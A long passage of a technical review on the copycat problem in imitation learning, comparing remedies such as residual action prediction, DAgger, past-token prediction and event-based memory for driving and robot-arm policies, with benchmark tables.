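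| First network | Second network | Success (%) | Timeouts per 100 | Collisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest frame | Full history | 49.3 | 12.0 | 39.4 |
| Full history | Full history | 37.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| Full history | Newest frame | 31.7 | 40.0 | 28.3 |
| Newest frame | Newest frame | 13.8 | 11.9 | 74.9 |

Even with two networks that see different inputs, it matters which input produces the rough action. When the rough action came from the full history and the second network received the newest frame, cars ran out of time more than three times as often as with PrimeNet. This fits the idea that copying entered through the rough action. Without any history, the cars rarely got stuck but collided in about three-quarters of episodes.

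Success fell to 39.8% when the hint given to the second network was features from an early layer of the first network instead of its action, and to 44.8% with late-layer features. This order fits the theory, because an action is easier to use than a set of image features. Changing where ζ entered the second network made little difference, with success rates between 49.3% and 51.4%.

Removing the stop-gradient lowered success to 44.4% and raised timeouts to 17.1. Fully training the first network before starting the second gave 47.3% success, with fewer timeouts but more collisions. Wen and colleagues suggest that a finished first network gives such a good hint from the start that the second learns to rely on it too much. This explanation is tentative because the difference in success is smaller than the spread between runs.

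They also changed the throttle part of ζ by hand in a trained policy. This affected the final action strongly when the car was starting and less once it was moving. This is desirable because the decision to start should depend on the newest frame, while past frames help the policy judge speed afterwards.

### Residual prediction: remembering what changed

Chuang and colleagues take the opposite approach to PrimeNet. Instead of making the current frame easier to use, they try to filter what the policy learns from the past. Their network has two streams. The *memory stream* receives the full history and learns to predict the *action residual*, which is the change in the expert's action:

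rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

The *policy stream* receives the current frame and an internal summary mₜ from the memory stream, and predicts the action itself. A stop-gradient prevents errors in this prediction from training the memory stream. Without it, the memory stream would learn to include the previous action in mₜ, because that is the easiest way to reduce those errors.

The choice of target comes from information theory. Chuang and colleagues want the summary to contain information about the current action that the previous action doesn't already provide. This quantity is the conditional mutual information I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁). It is hard to maximise directly, so they derive a lower bound, writing H for entropy, or uncertainty:

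I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = I(mₜ; rₜ | aₜ₋₁)

= H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ, aₜ₋₁)

≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ)

The first line holds because, given aₜ₋₁, knowing aₜ is the same as knowing rₜ. The second is the definition of conditional mutual information. The third holds because conditioning on one less quantity can't reduce uncertainty. H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) depends only on the recordings, so training can raise the bound only by making rₜ easier to predict from mₜ.

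Predicting the change in action discourages copying, because recovering the previous action helps much less in predicting the change than in predicting the next action itself. In the earlier example, where successive actions had a correlation of 0.95, the previous action explains about 90% of the variance in the next action but only 2.5% of the variance in the change.

### What the bound leaves open

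The bound doesn't limit how much information about the previous action the summary contains. A summary containing both the change and an exact copy of aₜ₋₁ would do just as well as one containing only the change. Chuang and colleagues say their objective can't guarantee that all of this information is removed, and they rely on the network's limited capacity to discard what isn't needed. When they trained a small network to recover the previous action from the summary, its error was 0.075, compared with 0.048 for a plain history policy, so the summary contained less information about that action but still some.

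A later result clarifies the role of limited capacity. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a small network learns the operator's correction to an existing policy's proposed action. The paper proves that if the network also receives the proposed action as input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action, because adding or subtracting the proposed action turns any solution to one problem into a solution to the other.

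The same reasoning applies to the memory stream if it can recover the previous action exactly from past frames. For an ideal network, predicting the change would then be equivalent to predicting the action. Residual prediction must therefore depend on what real networks learn easily and on the separation between the two streams. In the robot paper's simulated task, the existing policy succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding a correction network raised this to 95.0% when the network didn't receive the proposed action, but lowered it to 40.0% when it did.

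Changes in action are also just as rare when a model is trained to predict them. In the traffic light example, a memory stream that always predicts no change is right on 398 of 399 frames. Such a stream has learned nothing about the light, so the policy stream has to recognise the light from the current frame. Driving recordings are less extreme. In the CARLA100 data, the squared change in action was below 0.001 on 69% of frames and at least 0.1 on 9%.

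### Tests of the two streams

The next table gives successes per 100 episodes on the dense-traffic routes of CARLA NoCrash, with averages and standard deviations over three trained policies. Some results come from the paper's supplement, *Resolving Copycat Problems via Residual Action Prediction*.

| Version | Successes |
|---|---|
| Full method | 52.0 ± 2.3 |
| Memory stream predicts the previous action | 47.0 ± 5.1 |
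| Full method without the stop-gradient | 45.0 ± 5.3 |
| Memory stream predicts the current action | 41.3 ± 1.9 |
| Plain history policy | 34.1 ± 7.5 |
| Two streams, both with the full history | 23.7 ± 3.1 |
| Single-frame policy | 13.1 ± 1.8 |
| Memory stream alone | 0 |

Chuang and colleagues tested two ways of driving with the memory stream alone, and both failed in every episode. One added the predicted change to the policy's own last action, so any error carried over into later actions. The other trained a new controller to choose an action from the summary. They conclude that predicting changes removes information about the current scene as well as the past action, so the policy stream is essential.

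The result for a memory stream that predicts the previous action is harder to explain. This target trains the summary to contain exactly the information the method is meant to remove, yet the policy succeeded in 47 episodes, well above a plain history policy. The full method succeeded in five more, but that gap isn't conclusive with three trained policies and a standard deviation of about five. Much of the gain over the plain history policy may come from giving the policy stream only the current frame and preventing it from shaping the memory, whatever the memory contains.

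Separating the two streams matters. When both received the full history and the policy stream used ordinary cloning, successes fell to 23.7 per 100 episodes and timeouts rose from 36.1 to 48.7, so the extra parameters can't explain the gain. Adding a second target, the change over two steps, left success almost unchanged at 52.6, and using four such targets gave 50.7.

Residual prediction also helped on MuJoCo tasks with rendered images, raising the average reward from 614 to 800 on Walker2D, from 615 to 914 on HalfCheetah and from 258 to 372 on Humanoid. In later tests by Seo and colleagues on joint positions, however, it scored below plain cloning in every setting. The method's value may depend on whether the policy sees images or joint positions, but the two sets of experiments also used different recordings and networks.

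### Switching memory on and off

A newer approach, *Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds a gate to a robot policy. At each step, this small network uses the current image and the robot's own state to turn the policy's access to its history on or off. In one task, where a robot had to return a cube to a bin whose colour it had to remember, the gate was off 73% of the time.

Training the gate together with the policy didn't work well. More history usually lowers the training error, so the gate tended to stay on. A penalty for using history could make the gate use too little of it. Gao and colleagues instead train two policies, one with memory and one without, and compare their errors on recordings that neither trained on. They label a step as needing memory if the policy without it does significantly worse. They train the gate on these labels, then freeze its weights and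 train the final policy on all the data.

This procedure guards against overfitting, but copying can also lower the error on held-out recordings. In the traffic light example, a light that looks green to the stopped car is still red about six times in seven. On those frames, the history policy correctly keeps braking and the single-frame policy is wrong. A gate trained on these comparisons would learn that memory is usually needed when a stopped car's light looks green, which is when copying does the most harm. Gao and colleagues tested robot arms on quite different tasks, so this is a possible weakness, not an observed failure.

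*MOON*, which clears a navigation robot's history only after an alarm, reports that most of the harm from a long history remained when copies of the current frame or random noise replaced the past images. Much of the harm in those policies therefore didn't depend on what the past images showed.

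## Letting the policy act and correcting it: the case that offline fixes are not enough

Most of the remedies so far train a policy on the expert's recordings and never let it act during training. If copying comes from feedback and covariate shift, as Spencer and colleagues argue, the policy needs to train on the situations its own behaviour produces.

### When recordings are enough

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis because the policies that de Haan and colleagues tested could observe every relevant variable. Cloning would then learn the right policy if it had unlimited recordings of every situation and a network able to represent the expert, so Spencer and colleagues blame limited data or a network that can't match the expert.

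They concede that a hidden common cause would make cloning fail even with unlimited data. This matters for driving, where the expert often knows more than the policy. For example, CARLA's expert program can read the simulator's internal state, while the policy may have only a camera. The objection is convincing for de Haan and colleagues' tasks, but it doesn't rule out a causal problem in camera-based driving.

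Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes:

| Regime | Can the policy match the expert? | Does the expert visit every situation the policy reaches? | Extra cost of cloning over T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | None, with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | At most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²ε |

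Here ε is the policy's error rate in situations the expert visits, and u is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over. C is the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often the policy visits a situation to how often the expert does. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1%, u = 1 and C = 5, the limit is 5 extra mistakes in the Goldilocks regime and 100 in the hard one, compared with an ideal of about 1.

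For the Goldilocks regime, they propose a family of methods called ALICE, which needs a simulator but no new expert labels. The simplest version runs the policy in the simulator, estimates how often it reaches each situation, and multiplies the cloning error on each recorded frame by

(how often the policy visits the situation) / (how often the expert visits it)

This resembles keyframe weighting, except that ALICE derives its weights from the policy's own driving. A car that copies its past actions spends far more time stopped at green lights than the expert does, so the few recorded frames of a car stopped at a green light get a high weight.

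Weighting frames can't help with situations missing from the expert's data. If the expert always pulls away as soon as the light turns green, no frame shows a car that has stood at a green light for two seconds. Even the traffic light example therefore belongs to the hard regime if the policy's history is long enough to reveal the delay. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice.

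Their experiments couldn't settle the matter because the standard benchmarks were too easy. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 3258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3554, and 4605 on HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 4487, so ALICE had almost nothing to improve. When Wen and colleagues hid the velocities in 2020, a cloned history policy earned about a sixth of the expert's reward on Hopper. The two tests used different experts and data, but the contrast fits the idea that missing information moves a task out of the easy regime.

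### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A second explanation for copying is that the model lacks information the expert had. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but not told where the prize is, learns that the opened box always contains it. If the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because it treats its own guess as if an informed expert had made it.

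Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the policy observes afterwards. The two ways of updating on an action are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The first formula is right when the expert acted, because the expert's choice depends on θ, and the second is right when the policy acted without knowing θ. The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, so the factor P(a | θ) drops out. The policy can still learn about θ from the consequences of its action, but not from having chosen it.

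They demonstrate the difference with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the policy pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of 6. The lack of a payout divides them by 3. The odds therefore double overall, which makes the policy more likely to pull arm 3 again even though it won nothing.

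In three runs of 20 pulls each, the policy that used the first formula settled on a wrong arm in two of them, while the policy that used the second came to favour the best arm in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the result.

A cloned policy makes the same mistake at the traffic light. The expert's braking was good evidence that the light was still red. Once the policy is driving, its own braking is not evidence about the light, but the policy still uses it as a sign of red.

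*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) connects this account with covariate shift. In its tasks, the policy lacks some information at first but could work it out from history. In one, a simulated HalfCheetah must run at a target speed that only the expert knows, while the policy observes whether it is running above or below that speed. Adding five steps of history lowered a cloned policy's average reward but caused no such sharp decline for a policy trained with DAgger. A second task, with a simulated Ant, showed the same pattern.

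They also prove that cloning's early mistakes can lower its average reward indefinitely, even if its later errors on the expert's data shrink to zero. They conclude that interaction is necessary to prevent copying, which is too strong a claim for every task because the theorem shows only that such problems exist. In their tests on the slot machine, cloning matched the expert at some noise levels and failed at others, and a small change in the noise could change the outcome.

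### How DAgger changes the labels

DAgger breaks the link between the past action and the correct one by collecting cases where they differ. If the copying car from the traffic light example never moves during the same 400 frames, it spends the last 100 stopped at a green light, and the expert labels each of those frames "throttle".

| Frames with a predecessor | Errors from copying | Errors from following the light |
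|---|---|---|
| Expert's recording (399) | 1 | 8 |
| Policy's own drive (399) | 100 | 8 |
| Both (798) | 101 | 16 |

After one round, copying the past action is a much worse rule than following the light. The new frames also change what the past action implies about the light. In the combined data, when the car is stopped and the light looks green, it really is green about nine times in ten, up from one in seven. The network still receives its past action, but that action no longer predicts the label well enough to outweigh the light's appearance.

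Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, giving the policy four recent images and its last six actions. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it. With DAgger, the policy reached those positions itself, the expert labeled them, and the policy learned to escape. This shows that training on the policy's own mistakes helps, but the test doesn't separate the effect of copying past actions from the effect of other gaps in the data.

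A handwriting test of DAgger comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. A program read words one letter at a time, using its previous guess as an input. Without that input, it identified 82% of letters. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when the program was trained with the correct previous letter, and to 85.5% when DAgger trained it on its own guesses. The gain is small, perhaps because only one part of the input depended on earlier output.

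Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger was designed for covariate shift, not for hidden information. Its advantage over cloning would shrink if the policy could match the expert exactly. But when the expert knows something the policy doesn't, training still requires labels on the policy's own actions, however large the network or dataset. Recordings can't supply these labels because they don't show what would have happened if the expert had taken the policy's action instead. A different recording that begins with the policy's action doesn't show this either, since the expert in it may have chosen that action because the hidden fact was different.

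DAgger doesn't always eliminate copying, and Lee's drone policies still copied after DAgger training. It also can't make up for information the policy never receives. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the error that arises because the policy can't represent the expert.

### The expert and the practice runs

DAgger's main drawback is that it needs an expert who can label whatever situations the policy reaches. This is easy when the expert is a program, but a human has to say how to steer while the car does something else, which Spencer and colleagues describe as cognitively challenging. Chuang and colleagues allowed DAgger 150,000 expert labels in their CARLA tests. At ten labels a second, a person would need more than four hours of continuous work to provide them.

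The policy must also practise while it is still bad at the task. Ross and colleagues trained policies on a racing game whose track floats in space. The cloned policy kept falling off even when it was trained on more laps of expert driving, while the policy trained with DAgger never fell off after 15 rounds of training. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a real car can't be reset this way after a crash.

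Ross and colleagues also let the expert control some of the steps in early rounds. In the Mario game, halving the expert's share each round gave an average distance of 3030, compared with 2980 when the policy had full control after the first round. They suggest that the expert helped by freeing Mario from places where he would otherwise have stayed stuck, producing the same frame repeatedly. Sharing control can also make practice safer, but the method only works if the policy makes some of its own mistakes.

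### Replacing the expert with a recorded path

Canevaro and colleagues avoid the need for new labels in DriveMLP by rewarding the policy for staying close to a recorded drive. The policy controls the car in simulation while all other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Because those vehicles don't respond to the car, the expert's recorded path remains a usable reference after the policy makes a mistake. The reward at each step is

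0.7 · exp(−d / 3k) + 0.3 · exp(−|v − v*| / 4)

where d is the distance from the expert's position, k is how far the expert moved in that step, and v and v* are the speeds of the car and the expert in metres per second. A small constant prevents division by zero when the expert is stationary. If the expert has pulled away and reached 10 metres per second while the policy's car is still standing, the speed term falls to 8% of its maximum. The policy therefore pays for inertia at every step, whereas cloning penalises it only at the changepoint.

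The comparison of policies with and without the car's own state, such as its speed and steering angle, used nuPlan with replayed traffic and included a transformer trained by behavior cloning.

| Network | Training | Without own state | With own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer | Cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| Small network | Driving with the reward | 78.79 | 90.38 |

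The transformer's lower score supports the view that the effect of this information depends on how a policy is trained. But the cloned policies' losses are less certain than the other policy's gain of almost 12 points. The paper gives no repeated runs for this test, so the small network's loss of 1.3 points could be chance. The cloned policies were also poor planners. PlanTF, another planner trained on recordings, scored 84.3 on the same benchmark. But Diffusion Planner, a stronger cloned planner, reportedly lost about 10 points when given its own state, which makes it more believable that this information hurts cloned policies.

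The comparison doesn't isolate the value of letting the policy act, either. Cloning used about a million training scenarios and the reward-trained policy about 270,000, the two datasets were prepared differently, and the methods optimised different objectives. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which lets the policy drive but has to learn a reward from the recordings, scored only 51.7 with the same network. Letting the policy drive was therefore not enough on its own, and the quality of the feedback mattered a great deal.

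Canevaro and colleagues did not measure copying either. Their policy outputs steering and acceleration, which are hard to choose well without knowing the current speed. Much of the 12-point gain could come from that information, whether or not the policy tended to copy. The inputs also left out the car's own past states and actions, so the result is more relevant to the inertia problem than to copying in policies that use history.

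### Same past, different goal

Zhou and colleagues designed a test in which extrapolating the past should fail. They built a closed-loop simulator for the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of real driving, and took 3,888 scenarios with a moving car. For each one, they kept the original second of history and searched the map for other places the car could reach by turning, changing lane or going straight, which produced 9,096 combinations of history and goal. A planner that only continues its past motion can't be right for all the goals that share a history.

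Their cloned planner, MTR, predicts six possible paths. Their joint method, MTR-SAC, gives a second policy MTR's internal features and the car's position, velocity and goal. Reinforcement learning trains this second policy, rewarding progress, smooth driving and reaching the goal, and penalizing coming too close to other vehicles or the road edge. The table gives the percentage of scenarios with each outcome when simulated drivers controlled the other vehicles.

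| Goals | Planner | Reached goal | Collided | Left road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cloning | 51.0 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 32.7 |
| Original | Reinforcement learning | 4.4 | 33.9 | 56.0 | 5.7 |
| Original | Joint | 58.0 | 27.3 | 14.2 | 0.5 |
| Changed and original | Cloning | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| Changed and original | Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
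| Changed and original | Joint | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

The joint planner reached many more of the changed goals, but it collided or left the road in 49% of scenarios, twice as often as the cloned planner. Giving more weight to the safety penalties made it leave the road slightly less often but collide more often. Reinforcement learning alone may have done poorly because it trained for only ten passes through the data.

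The test is a good idea, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from less copying. The joint planner received the goal as an input, but MTR didn't. The simulator followed whichever of MTR's six paths came nearest to the goal, so MTR would do worse on changed goals even if it responded perfectly to everything it observed. Zhou and colleagues label the last column "stuck", but it includes any car that stayed on the road and didn't crash but never came within two metres of its goal, even one that drove safely down the wrong street. A fairer test would give both planners the goal and train both on varied goals.

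### The reply from the offline side

Researchers who work on offline remedies accept much of this diagnosis. In 2021, Wen and colleagues attributed the copycat problem to distribution shift when the policy can't observe everything. They disagree with Spencer and Swamy about what to do when the policy can't practise. Chuang and colleagues call DAgger an "oracle" because it uses interaction and labels that offline methods don't have. On this view, an offline method should be compared with plain cloning on the same recordings.

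Cloning also has more theoretical support than the T²ε bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies policies trained to maximise the probability of the expert's actions. If the expert is deterministic and the policy can represent it with the same rule at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the length of the task. Interactive methods can't improve on this without further assumptions. The result strongly supports cloning in the easy regime, but it doesn't apply to a policy that lacks the expert's information, because that policy can't represent the expert.

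Swamy and colleagues object that offline remedies for copying have no strong guarantees. That is true, but a remedy without them can still work on a particular task. The adversarial method, for example, performed nearly as well as DAgger on some of the 2020 robot tasks. *Physical AI* adds that learning from human demonstrations has solved some robot tasks where the reinforcement-learning methods tested against it failed.

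Simulators make practice safe but introduce their own errors. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the human driver's path among the original traffic, the car reached its goal in 99.8% of scenarios. With simulated drivers around it, the same path succeeded in only 82.3% and collided in 17.6%. The drop is partly because a replayed car can't respond to the new traffic, but it also means that the simulated drivers behaved differently from the real ones. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, DriveMLP scored 86.5 and the recorded human path 82.0, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean better driving on a real road. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet fully shown that such planners, which receive lists of objects instead of camera images, can transfer from simulation to real cars.

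## The opposite view: making the policy use its past

Most remedies for copying make a policy rely less on its past, but researchers who train robot arms often need a policy to rely on it more. A robot adding two scoops of sugar to a cup gets much the same camera image before each scoop, so it has to remember whether it has already added one. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 16 simulated tasks like this, in which identical images can require different actions. It compares 14 ways of giving a policy memory, and none did best across all the tasks.

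### Too much dependence or too little

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, asked whether diffusion policies, now common in robot manipulation, still copy their past actions. A diffusion policy generates actions by starting from a random sequence and removing the noise in several steps, guided by the observations. Different starting noise can lead to different ways of doing a task, whereas a *regression policy*, trained to minimise squared error, outputs something close to their average.

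They reused a measure that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020. A small network learns to predict each action from earlier actions alone, first on the demonstrations and then on the policy's own runs. The *action predictability ratio* is

(prediction error on the demonstrations) / (prediction error on the policy's runs)

If the error is 0.02 on the demonstrations and 0.01 on the policy's runs, the ratio is 2, which suggests copying. If the error on the policy's runs is instead 0.2, the ratio is 0.1, and the policy's actions depend less on its earlier actions than the expert's do.

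On three simulated tasks, regression policies had ratios above 1, as the copycat account predicts. Diffusion policies with the same history had ratios roughly 10 to 100 times lower than the demonstrations'. Torne and colleagues conclude that these policies use past actions too little.

The ratio is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because actions can become harder to predict regardless of how much the policy uses its history. Sampling adds randomness to a diffusion policy's actions, and a robot that has gone off course may move erratically. The diffusion policies with history never succeeded on two of the three tasks.

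### Past-token prediction

Their remedy, *past-token prediction* (PTP), has four steps:

1. Train an image encoder as part of a policy that receives only two frames.
2. Freeze the encoder and store its features for every recorded frame.
3. Train the rest of the policy on long histories of these features. From the observations oₜ₋ₖ to oₜ, it predicts all the actions from aₜ₋ₖ to aₜ₊ₕ, both past and future.
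4. At run time, sample several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did.

The past actions are not inputs in step 3, so the network has to work them out from the observations. Step 4 chooses the candidate with the smallest value of

Σ ‖âτ − aτ‖², summed over τ from t−k to t−1

where âτ is the reconstructed action and aτ the executed one. The robot then carries out the future part of that candidate. Sampling five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

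The table gives success rates in simulation, averaged over three seeds. The last two tasks require memory. In the ALOHA task, for example, a robot moves a block to the centre and then returns it to its starting place.

| Policy | Push-T | Square | Tool hang | Transport | ALOHA | Long square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, short history | 67 | 79 | 51 | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| Diffusion, 16 frames | 59 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
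| Diffusion, 16 frames and PTP | 62 | 89 | 75 | 67 | 98 | 93 |
| Regression, short history | 64 | 19 | 14 | 48 | 43 | 0 |
| Regression, 16 frames | 31 | 78 | 40 | 51 | 100 | 89 |
| Regression, 16 frames and PTP | 40 | 74 | 41 | 63 | 99 | 90 |

A longer history lowered the diffusion policies' average from 49.5% to 16.5%, and adding PTP raised it to 80.7%. For regression policies, history alone raised the average from 31.3% to 64.8%, and PTP added only three points. Plain regression already solved both memory tasks. PTP therefore seems to correct a weakness of these particular diffusion policies. Regression policies benefited from history even with a ratio above 1.

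History length mattered most on tasks that required memory. When the diffusion policy with PTP chose a new action at every step, it succeeded in 2% of long-square episodes with two or four frames of history, 11% with eight and 81% with sixteen. On four real-robot tasks, such as moving exactly two scoops or swapping one mug for another, PTP averaged 70% success. Policies with a short history averaged 15%, and those with a long history but no PTP almost always failed on three of the four tasks.

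### Copying as one shortcut among several

Mark and colleagues also want the policy to use its past, but doubt that an extra training target is enough. They argue that copying past actions is only one of many misleading patterns a policy can learn from a long history. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators produce very few of them. For example, if a robot adding sugar to a cup misses the sugar twice, its history is unlike any in the recordings, even though the current state, an empty cup, is familiar.

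Their real-robot tests fit this argument. The history policies received four or five past frames, three to eight seconds apart, while the robot acted 50 times a second. Frames that far apart reveal little about the previous action, yet adding them lowered success on two of four tasks. In a task with marshmallows, the policy sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

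Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, used direct interventions to find a different shortcut. In their RoboMME task, a robot moves a cube a set number of times and then presses a button. The policy's memory held 32 timestamped frames, evenly spaced over the episode. Adding two harmless five-second pauses cut successes from 47 to 16 out of 50, almost always because the robot pressed the button too early. Keeping the pauses out of memory brought success back to within three episodes of the original level.

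This happens because the demonstrations proceed at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time. Speeding up the time stamps by half, without any pause, also made the robot stop early, and slowing them down made it repeat too often. Removing the time stamps didn't solve the problem, because the frames from a pause still took up space in memory. A method that erases only the previous action would still let the policy use elapsed time to estimate how many repetitions it has completed.

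Mark and colleagues also tested whether a better training target would help. In one simulated task, a robot enters a seven-digit code, and the policy has to know how many buttons it has already pressed. They trained the network to predict that number. Its accuracy improved on new demonstrations but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs, and the share of buttons pressed correctly fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. They conclude that the limiting factor is the data's coverage of histories. One task can't establish that in general, but it shows that a network trained on perfect labels can still learn to predict them from cues that work only on expert recordings.

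As the number of demonstrations on the mug task grew to 900, the plain history policy first got worse and then caught up with the paper's own method. In the driving tests by Codevilla and colleagues, by contrast, failures from standing still increased with more data. The mug recordings came from five operators with different habits, so additional recordings probably added more variety than extra hours of routine driving did.

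### A few meaningful frames

Big Picture Policies (BPP) gives the policy the current frame and a few past frames that show important events, such as a drawer opening. These past frames are also called keyframes, but BPP selects them by what happens in the scene, while keyframe weighting selects actions that earlier actions don't predict.

Once a second, BPP sends the latest wrist-camera images to a vision-language model and asks a question such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug. It stores the first frame of each series of consecutive "yes" answers, so two attempts that differ only in their failed grasps can give the policy the same history. Each answer takes three to five seconds to arrive, so BPP hides events from the last three seconds during training. This delay also excludes the recent frames from which a policy could infer its last action.

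The table gives results on real robots in per cent. For the stacking puzzle, they are the average share of the task completed.

| Task | BPP | PTP | Plain history | Current frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshmallows | 65 | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Mug replacement | 60 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Stacking puzzle | 56 | 52 | 21 | 6.5 |
| Drawer search | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Average | 53.6 | 31.8 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

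BPP did best on every task, but the tests were small. The drawer result is six successes in 18 trials, and BPP and PTP each completed the whole stacking puzzle in only two of 18 trials. BPP also depends on a person choosing the right events for each task, and a wrong answer from the vision-language model can make the robot stop early.

PTP helped on the mug and stacking tasks, where past actions show which stage the robot has reached, but not on the other two. A robot arm pulls away from a drawer in much the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so the movement doesn't reveal which happened. In a simulated task with lemons, past actions also encoded where each lemon had been, which was irrelevant and encouraged overfitting. Mark and colleagues offer this explanation after seeing the results, but it suggests that predicting past actions should help when those actions reveal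 the state of the task.

Later methods build on both ideas. *KEMO* stores event frames as memory and uses the same events to decide which training errors get more weight. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) trains a memory to reconstruct past images, actions and robot states, and to estimate progress. Training it to estimate progress could encourage the clock shortcut if the demonstrations have a steady pace.

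The best results on RoboMME now come from a model that didn't learn the tasks by imitation. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6-Astra directed the arm itself and succeeded in 92.1% of episodes, compared with 60.8% for the best leaderboard policy trained on the demonstrations. The systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to shortcuts, and the simulator paused while GPT-6-Astra chose each action.

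### How much history helps

A long history isn't always harmful, even without a special remedy. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies with different amounts of data and simulated histories of up to 80 steps. In one task, the robot pushes a block to the centre and then back to where it started. Although this task requires memory, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones when trained on 24 demonstrations, but better when trained on 48 or 96.

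The failures were mostly in pushing rather than remembering, since policies with long histories usually chose the correct side when they managed to return the block to either one. On another task with little data, longer histories lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered success. Copying produces this pattern, but so do other kinds of overfitting, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure copying. *WorldToken* (2026) similarly found that prediction error was still falling at ten steps of history, while success peaked at five.

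The study also casts doubt on the explanation for why PTP works. The original diffusion policy code already predicted past actions, and Agarwal and colleagues found no clear benefit from this alone. Freezing the image encoder, which Torne and colleagues presented as a way to save computation, contributed to success on most tasks. Choosing among candidates made almost no difference, with 176 successes in 200 against 175 on one task and 190 against 188 on another. The type of transformer that Torne and colleagues used also performed badly in these tests, which may explain why their plain history policies failed so completely. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

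Mark and colleagues found that freezing the encoder lowered the score on the code-entry task from 55.5% to 43.5%. However, they froze it without also predicting past actions, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the two changes work better together.

The number of actions a policy predicts at once also matters. Mark and colleagues found that predicting 50 actions instead of 10 greatly improved a plain history policy, even when the robot carried out only the first 10. One likely reason is that copying past actions works less well for predicting actions further ahead. If successive actions have a correlation of 0.95 and the correlation falls by the same factor at every step, actions 50 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08.

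Agarwal and colleagues recommend varying the history length during training when data are scarce. This made long-history policies perform as well as the best short-history ones. The method resembles history dropout in that it withholds part of the past. *AR-VLA* (2026), whose policy builds on its own past actions, also hides history at random, at a rate of 0.6. Its success rate rose from 36.5% with one step of history to 61.5% with 20, then fell slightly to 59.4% with 40.

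Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, studied how policies use the robot's own position and gripper state, which resemble a car's ego-motion. Their policy combined a pretrained vision-language model with a module that generates actions. In simulated kitchen tasks, they gave the policy from 1 to 96 frames of this state. About eight frames worked well, while long histories hurt performance, especially on tasks that required precise movements of knobs and switches.

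On 20 multi-stage tasks, giving the action module eight frames instead of one raised the success rate from 28.2% to 39.0%. Eight copies of the current frame gave only 30.8%, so most of the gain came from information about change over time. In the one task tested this way, replacing the real history with copies changed the policy's actions about five times as much at the boundaries between stages as within a stage. A policy that merely continued its last movement would have had trouble at those boundaries, but the eight-frame policy got through the last one more often than the one-frame policy. Most comparisons used a single training seed.

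### Erasing and keeping

PTP trains the network to keep information about the previous action, while the adversarial method trains it to discard that information. But the adversary doesn't remove what the correct current action already reveals, and it targets only the previous action, so in principle a policy could lose that and still remember a scoop from twenty seconds earlier. Both approaches compare a policy's dependence on past actions with the expert's. Torne, Mark and Agarwal didn't test the adversary on their tasks, so there is no direct comparison.

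Ortega and colleagues distinguish between an action and its consequences, which helps to reconcile the two views. Sugar is in the cup no matter who put it there, so a policy can safely rely on having seen it fall in, but not on its own braking at a traffic light.

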